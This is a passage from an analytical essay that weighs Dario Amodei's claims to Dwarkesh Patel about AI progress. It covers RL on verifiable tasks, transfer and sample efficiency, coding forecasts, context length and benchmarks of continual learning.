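Another of Anthropic's experiments supports Mowshowitz's point about checkable parts. Claude-based agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, which turned an open research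 question into a task with a number to maximize. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Anthropic recognizes that people are still better than models at choosing problems and knowing which results to trust. It thinks models may eventually learn this judgment, as they learned to explain jokes after failing at it for a time. That may be right, but the figures so far don't show that models will learn it as quickly as they learned to code.

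### Practice and real work

In September 2026 Patel discussed the gap between training environments and real work with three researchers from outside the biggest companies. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, agreed with Beren Millidge's scenario, described earlier, of AI that excels only in environments and benchmarks. Schulman knows the problem of training on judgements well, because at OpenAI he led the work on human feedback that produced ChatGPT.

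Schulman said that models keep catching up with people in some areas, but then their weaknesses limit them, especially poor judgement and not checking their own work well enough. A new model impresses everyone but starts to feel dumb after about a month of use. He expected this cycle to repeat, though he couldn't say how often. For now, a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make that person a hundred times more productive.

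*我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese account by 张 (Zhang), includes more of the conversation. In it, Schulman says that transfer from verifiable tasks to less verifiable ones does happen, though nobody had reason to expect it beforehand. He says much the same about next-token prediction leading to deeper understanding. This is useful support for Amodei from someone who doesn't work for Anthropic. Schulman's account also means that the field has no good way to forecast how far such transfer will go.

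Schulman had also noticed that after RL, models write a narrower range of fiction and keep returning to the same themes and character names. Writing a novel is one of Amodei's three examples of tasks whose results are hard to check, and training may make a model's writing less original even as it makes the model more capable in general.

Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, distinguished research with a clear target from open-ended science, where choosing the target is the main achievement. His example was Alec Radford's decision to train models to predict text when DeepMind was pursuing intelligence through games. Optimizing game scores would never have led to that idea. Millidge thought that AI would have to work for long periods without going badly wrong, proposing goals, pursuing them, judging the results and setting new goals. Schulman expected that deciding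 what people actually want would be the last part of the work left to humans.

Despite their doubts, their forecasts were fairly short. Schulman expected AI to beat the best human experts at all computer-based intellectual work in three or four years, Millidge in about five and O'Neill in five to ten. Millidge added that some fields would lag simply because nobody would use the compute needed to train models for them. Unlike the obstacle Amodei describes, this one would affect even tasks that are easy to check.

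### Theorems and research chores

AI has made rapid progress in maths since the interview. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath in September 2026, where the best score in July 2025 was about 5%. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

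Results like these strongly support Amodei's confidence about verifiable tasks, but they are weaker evidence about tasks whose results are hard to check. Alpöge guided the approach until Claude overtook him near the end, and the problem had been open since 1859. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, accepted the proof but complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it, something a proof checker can't test for.

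AI agents seem much less able to complete everyday research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also highlights the October figure. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

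Amodei's distinction doesn't explain that range very well. Code that serves models is fairly easy to check, because it either runs at the required speed or it doesn't, while monitoring a training run can require judgement about whether something odd matters. Patel's idea of grindability may fit better, since serving code has to work within a huge live system that a developer can't easily copy a thousand times. The range might also arise because researchers hand over only simple monitoring and very hard coding. Whatever the reason, models don't necessarily do well on tasks that are easy to check.

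### The coding forecast

Amodei told Patel that end-to-end coding would arrive "in one or two years", barring an upheaval that could delay everything. That means between February 2027 and February 2028, so the forecast isn't due yet.

The first milestone is less settled than Amodei suggested. He said in February that models were already writing 90% of the code at Anthropic. In June the company reported that Claude had written "more than 80%" of the code it merged in May. Both figures could be right if he and the company counted code differently, but if Anthropic had clearly passed 90%, it would probably have said so. Mowshowitz thought Amodei's original prediction from the year before was wrong, mainly because Amodei had overestimated how quickly people would adopt the tools.

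Models are further from doing whole jobs without help. By Anthropic's measure, about one in four of the most open-ended coding sessions still failed or needed correction in May. The company also tested its automated code reviewer on past changes and found it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. Experienced engineers had missed those bugs, so the result is impressive, but a system that works alone also has to catch many of the other two-thirds.

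Models look more capable on benchmarks than in these records of daily work. Anthropic cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 could do software tasks that take people 12 hours. METR's usual measure is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Months later, OpenAI's agents succeeded slightly less than half the time on research tasks of two to four hours. The comparison is rough because the companies, models and tasks differ, but the gap is what one would expect if real work is harder than benchmark tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

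In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue.

The pace of improvement is nevertheless close to what Amodei's forecast requires. On OpenAI's tasks of two to four hours, the odds of success rose from 0.30 in March to 0.85 in October, a 2.85-fold increase in seven months. If they kept rising at that rate, the agents would reach 90% success about 16 months later, in February 2028. Two data points are a weak basis for a forecast, and the researchers may hand over harder tasks as the agents improve. The research tasks are also fairly short, so even 90% success would not amount to doing an engineer's whole job. On this evidence,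 the later end of Amodei's range is plausible and February 2027 looks too early.

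## Sample efficiency and learning on the job

Patel also asked Amodei why models need so much practice. An office worker can learn a new spreadsheet program in a few afternoons, without anyone building a special copy of it to practice on. People seem to be much more sample-efficient than models, meaning they improve more from the same amount of data or experience. Amodei agrees there is a gap but guesses that it doesn't matter.

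### Sutton's objection and Patel's version of it

Patel presented the objection as a paraphrase of Rich Sutton, whose "Bitter Lesson" Amodei had just mentioned. Patel said a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and compute, plus purpose-built environments, to learn to use Excel or a web browser. If developers have to build such skills in, he argued, they may be "scaling the wrong thing". He said he didn't know whether Sutton would put it this way.

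Sutton had put it rather differently five months earlier in *Richard Sutton – Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end* (2025), where he hardly mentioned cost. His main complaint was that language models have no goal. He said they learn what a person would say, but in normal use nothing shows them whether saying it was right, and they don't change when something unexpected happens.

Sutton came closer to Patel's version with what he calls the big world hypothesis, that the world is too large to teach an agent everything in advance. The agent therefore has to learn about its own clients and company as it works, and this learning should change its weights. He also said that the standard way of adjusting weights finds solutions to the training problems but does nothing to favor solutions that work on other problems. He thinks models that generalize well do so because researchers tinkered with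 them until they did.

Sutton told Patel, "We're not seeing transfer anywhere." He was talking about methods that reliably produce *good* transfer, and the evidence gives that claim more support than the literal one. The same maths training moved Qwen's and Gemma's scores in opposite directions on more than half of the outside tests. Taken literally, his statement is wrong, since several of the experiments described earlier found gains on tasks left out of RL training.

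Sutton wants agents that learn from a continuous stream of actions, sensations and rewards, as animals do, so more efficient language models would not satisfy him either. He thinks understanding a squirrel would get researchers most of the way to human intelligence. He has since co-founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to build such agents. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he now says language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

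The complaint about expense is therefore mostly Patel's own. Patel wrote in his December 2025 essay that the effort of designing environments and expert demonstrations implies that models lack the "critical core of learning". His best example was robotics. People can operate today's robots by remote control with very little training, so the hardware is already good enough for useful work. Yet developers have to go into a thousand homes to teach robots to pick up dishes and fold laundry.

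### Between evolution and a lifetime

Amodei called it a red herring to blame RL for poor sample efficiency, because pre-training has the same problem. Models read trillions of tokens, far more than people do. He suggested that this comparison leaves out evolution. A newborn's brain already has regions connected to the right inputs and outputs, whereas a model starts as random numbers, so training has to supply some of what people get from evolution as well as what they learn in a lifetime. He placed pre-training and RL somewhere between human evolution and human learning. He placed in-context learning, in which a model adapts to its current input without changing its weights, between people's long-term and short-term learning.

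Amodei has to explain why models train on so much more data than people learn from. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 essay, Patel estimated that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million by adulthood. DeepSeek pre-trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens, about 225,000 times as many. Patel put everything a person sees and hears at the equivalent of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. At 10 to 100 billion, the ratio would be between 450 and 4,500. But he doubts that the senses explain much of the gap, because people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as anyone else.

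Some of the extra data gives models knowledge that no person has. Amodei pointed out that a model knows more than he does about samurai, baseball and low-pass filters. A fairer test is how much data a model needs to learn one more skill, and the analogy with evolution is weakest there. Patel wrote that educated people don't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. A pre-trained model has already been through its substitute for evolution and childhood, yet developers still hire hundreds of experts to prepare examples for each new skill. The model may then attempt a task hundreds or thousands of times, where a student would practice it once or twice.

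### What a genome can store

The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so at two bits per letter it holds about 0.75 gigabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes corresponds to a full byte per letter.) Patel guesses that frontier models have around 5 trillion weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up 10 terabytes, over 13,000 times as much as the genome. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so the genome holds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per connection.

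The genome therefore can't contain anything like a trained network's weights. Patel thinks evolution produced something more like good training settings and a good loss function, while the equivalent of training still happens within each lifetime.

This rules out a simple version of Amodei's analogy, in which pre-training gives a model the knowledge that people inherit. A subtler version is still possible, because a few well-chosen megabytes could greatly reduce the data a learner needs. But if those megabytes contain a better way to learn, then people have a learning method that models lack, as Patel argued.

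Amodei could answer that pre-training produces a learning method too. Like evolution, which slowly and wastefully produced a fast learner, pre-training is a slow and wasteful process that produces a model able to pick up a pattern from a few examples. Amodei told Patel that trained models are "very good at learning and adapting" within a long context. If so, developers need to train on the trillions of tokens only once, and the important question is how well the finished model learns in context.

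### Sutskever's doubts

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, argued against the evolutionary explanation in *Ilya Sutskever — We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025). He accepted it for sight and movement, which animals have needed for hundreds of millions of years. It may be why a teenager can learn to drive in ten hours. But people also learn maths and programming well, and these are far too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concluded that people may "just have better machine learning, period".

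He said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and compared them to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours. A classmate who does very well after 100 hours will probably have the better career. In his view, companies make the problem worse by designing RL environments that resemble the tests they want to do well on.

Sutskever also doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and said the field was returning to an "age of research". Models have improved a lot since then, but through new methods as well as more compute, so their progress doesn't show that he was wrong. He says he has ideas about the missing principle but won't discuss them, so no one can assess that part of his argument.

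Making models larger would not close the gap either, even though larger models learn more from each token. In the pre-training law of Hoffmann and colleagues, the loss depends on the number of weights *N* and the number of training tokens *D*:

$$L(N,D) = L_\infty + aN^{-\alpha} + bD^{-\beta}$$

When a developer divides compute between the two in the best way, the law implies that *aN*<sup>−α</sup> equals β/α times *bD*<sup>−β</sup>. An infinitely large model would remove the *N* term completely. It could then reach the same loss with less data, *D*′:

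$$\frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With their values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the saving is a factor of about 8.5. Patel puts it at roughly ten and concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. The formula describes one way of training one kind of network, so it doesn't limit what a new method could do. But Amodei's hypothesis is that new methods don't matter very much. If the gap in sample efficiency turns out to matter, his seven factors include no obvious way to close it.

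### How little an attempt teaches

RL adds to the inefficiency because a long attempt yields so little information. Sutskever gave this as one reason RL can use so much compute, and he expects value functions to help. A value function estimates during an attempt how well it is going, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong.

In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord estimated the most that a model could learn from each token it processes:

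| Training | Information per token, at most |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, at the start | 16 bits |
| Pre-training, for most of the run | about 3 bits |
| RL with attempts of 10,000 tokens | 0.0001 bits |
| RL with attempts of a million tokens | 0.000001 bits |

He put the overall loss of information at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000 for the same amount of computing. He stressed that these are upper limits and that some bits are worth more than others.

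Ord suspected that breadth suffers most. DeepMind had hoped that its Atari programs would use what they learned in one game to play others, but training on one game usually made them worse at the next. Ord predicted that RL would bring fewer of the unplanned abilities that had surprised even the developers of GPT-3 and GPT-4.

Patel added a second problem in a 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website. When a model almost always fails, it learns very little from a reward. That is also when it learns most from seeing the right answer, as in pre-training. The table compares the two kinds of feedback for a single-token answer.

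| Chance of giving the right answer | Shown the answer | Told right or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 bits | 0.0002 bits |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

If each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes about the same compute, a model that started RL from scratch would spend most of its training learning almost nothing. Pre-training first has to make the model good enough to succeed occasionally.

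RL works very well, although by this reasoning it should hardly work at all. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), Beren Millidge of Zyphra observes that RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten updates, while ten updates of pre-training achieve practically nothing. He argues that the few bits from RL all concern success at the task, whereas most of what a model learns from predicting text is irrelevant to it. He has good evidence for this: training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than RL, even though it gives the model something to learn from every token. If the quantity of information were decisive, imitation would work far better.

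Millidge still thinks that RL can change a pre-trained model only a little, and that it improves the practiced task but does little for others. He says much the same of pre-training, which he thinks *appears* to generalize because ordinary text contains a huge variety of tasks. This supports both Amodei's plan to broaden RL as OpenAI once broadened pre-training and Patel's suspicion that developers will have to cover each kind of work themselves.

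RL's low information per token is compatible with Amodei's claim about log-linear returns. If RL always needed 10,000 times more compute than a more informative method, its curve would be further to the right on a logarithmic compute axis but have the same slope. The curve would flatten if the information per token kept falling, which could happen as companies move from short maths problems to tasks that take days.

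People learn more than one bit from each attempt. Patel gave the example of an entrepreneur who has built several companies. She learned little from whether the last one succeeded or failed, and a great deal from what she saw while building it. When he asked Sutton about this, Sutton said that agents should learn from everything they sense, and that reward is a small but crucial part of it.

### The video editor

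Patel asked why companies build all these environments if models learn so well in context. Amodei answered that the environments are meant to produce general ability. Patel then gave the example of his video editors, who spend months learning what his audience likes, what he likes, and how to balance the two. He asked when an AI would be able to learn what an editor knows after six months.

Amodei thought an AI could learn the job through research. If it could control a computer reliably, it would watch the earlier interviews, read what people said about them online, go through the edit history and question Patel and his staff. Patel said computer control wasn't his main difficulty, because he had the same trouble with text-only tasks, such as choosing the best clips from a transcript. Models did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job, but he couldn't help them improve.

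He had made this complaint in June 2025 on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, when he rated models five out of ten on tasks of this kind. He wrote that a child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting, and that rewriting a model's standing instructions produces nothing close to that. The models' work had evidently improved since then, but they still did not learn from him.

Amodei offered programming as a counterexample. Anthropic's customers rarely complain that Claude hasn't worked at their company for a year. A new engineer might need six months to understand a large program, he said, while the model "just did it in the context" by reading the code. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code is a written memory of the work, and few other jobs leave such a complete record.

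Amodei took this as support for his view. If reading the code is enough, everything the engineer had to learn was available as text. That is a fair point about programming, but it is little evidence about video editing, where much of what the editor knows was never written down. An AI could ask about it, as Amodei suggested, but Patel may not be able to explain his own taste, which an editor learns by trying a cut and seeing how Patel reacts.

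### Longer contexts

Amodei said that a million tokens can amount to days of human learning, since he would need days or weeks to read a million words. At 250 words a minute, it would take about 67 hours. Six months of work is about 1,000 hours, which comes to 2 million words at Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour. That is nearly 3 million tokens, which doesn't look hopelessly long compared with a million, although video would add many more.

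Patel was skeptical about longer contexts. He said they had grown from about 2,000 tokens with GPT-3 to 128,000 with GPT-4 Turbo in 2023, and had stayed in roughly the same range since. People also reported that models used very long inputs less well. Amodei replied that this was "an engineering and inference problem", not a research problem.

Memory is certainly a large part of the engineering. To avoid reprocessing everything for each new token, a model stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every token so far. Suppose it has 80 layers, each storing eight pairs of lists with 128 numbers per list, at two bytes per number:

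$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \approx 330{,}000 \text{ bytes per token}$$

A single conversation of a million tokens would take about 330 gigabytes of memory. One of a hundred million tokens, the most Patel mentioned, would take 33 terabytes. Engineers can reduce these amounts with more compact designs, and AI companies can buy more memory.

A LessWrong post, *When Memories Get Good*, suggests a cheaper way to avoid updating a model's weights. Developers would combine long contexts with good summaries and detailed documentation, so that the model could start each day by reading its notes. According to the post, developers don't simply train a model on each day's work, because this usually makes the model forget other things, or the day supplies too little useful data for more than tiny changes.

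### Measuring what models learn from experience

Researchers have only recently begun to test this properly. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists five benchmarks for learning across tasks, three of them from 2026.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative study. In one of its six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels. For example, prices for electronics are in cents, while other prices are in dollars. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory searches per question and scores higher for using fewer, so it benefits from remembering how the database works. Halfway through, the database changes, which makes some of what the agent has learned wrong.

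The researchers ran each system twice, once with its earlier experience and once starting fresh on every question. They calculated how much of the possible improvement the experience had brought:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{with}} - r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - r_{\text{without}}}$$

The best system in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full record of its earlier work in context, had a gain of 25.4%. An agent would have a gain of 25% if, for example, it scored 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, where the maximum was 1. When the same model kept notes instead, its gain was 18.2%. A more elaborate memory system called ACE reached only 8.6% and cost the most to run.

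Plain in-context learning beat the special memory systems, which partly supports Amodei but is less encouraging for the idea of replacing experience with summaries. The agents also kept wrong early conclusions after feedback had contradicted them, and relied too heavily on the latest examples. The evidence they needed was generally in their context, so a longer context would not obviously have helped. On the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, Claude Opus 4.7, the stronger model, had a slightly lower total score than Sonnet 4.6. However, a gain of 100% would require the highest possible score, and a skilled person might not get close to that either.

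*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) is closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in the same job. An agent must pass each assignment before starting the next, and can carry over what it learned about the tools, the data or the user's preferences. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

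Those figures look worse than they are, because one failure ends the series. A system that never learned anything but had a 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would complete about 24% of the tasks and pass about 46% of the assignments. The headline scores therefore can't show whether the agents learned from experience. The small effect of feedback is better evidence for Patel's complaint. When agents received comments on a failed assignment and could try once more, the median improvement was only 5.3 percentage points.

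As far as the published descriptions show, no system in either study changed its weights while working, so neither study tested continual learning in Sutton's sense. Both studies also came out before Claude Fable 5.2, which may do better.

### The forecast for continual learning

Amodei told Patel there was a "good chance" that continual learning would be solved "in the next year or two", or by February 2028 at the latest. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that in August 2025 he was already speaking of evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems", and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026.

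Douglas's prediction has less than a month left and looks wrong. In the September discussion, Millidge also told Patel that unsolved continual learning could help hold back superintelligence. O'Neill thought progress would depend on how far the current combination of transformers and RL falls short of the best learner that could run on a chip. Amodei's forecast still has time to come true, but he never said what would count as solving the problem. He might accept a very long context with good notes as a solution, though Sutton would not.

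Amodei also argued that AI might not need to learn on the job. He said pre-training, RL and in-context learning "may just be enough" for a country of geniuses, and would in any case bring in trillions of dollars. By June, Patel agreed with much of the commercial argument. A person who had to read every public program on GitHub before becoming a competent developer would never be worth training. An AI company can afford such inefficient training because it trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of uses. This works for skills that many customers need, but not for learning the preferences of a single customer, such as one podcaster.

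Patel still employs his editors, but his team has begun to use an AI agent for part of the editing. According to a sponsor's message in his September episode, the agent matches his notes to moments in a rough cut, consults a file of his preferences, and proposes edits and clips. An advertisement is poor evidence of how well this works, but the method is close to the one Amodei described, with the preferences written down for the agent to read.
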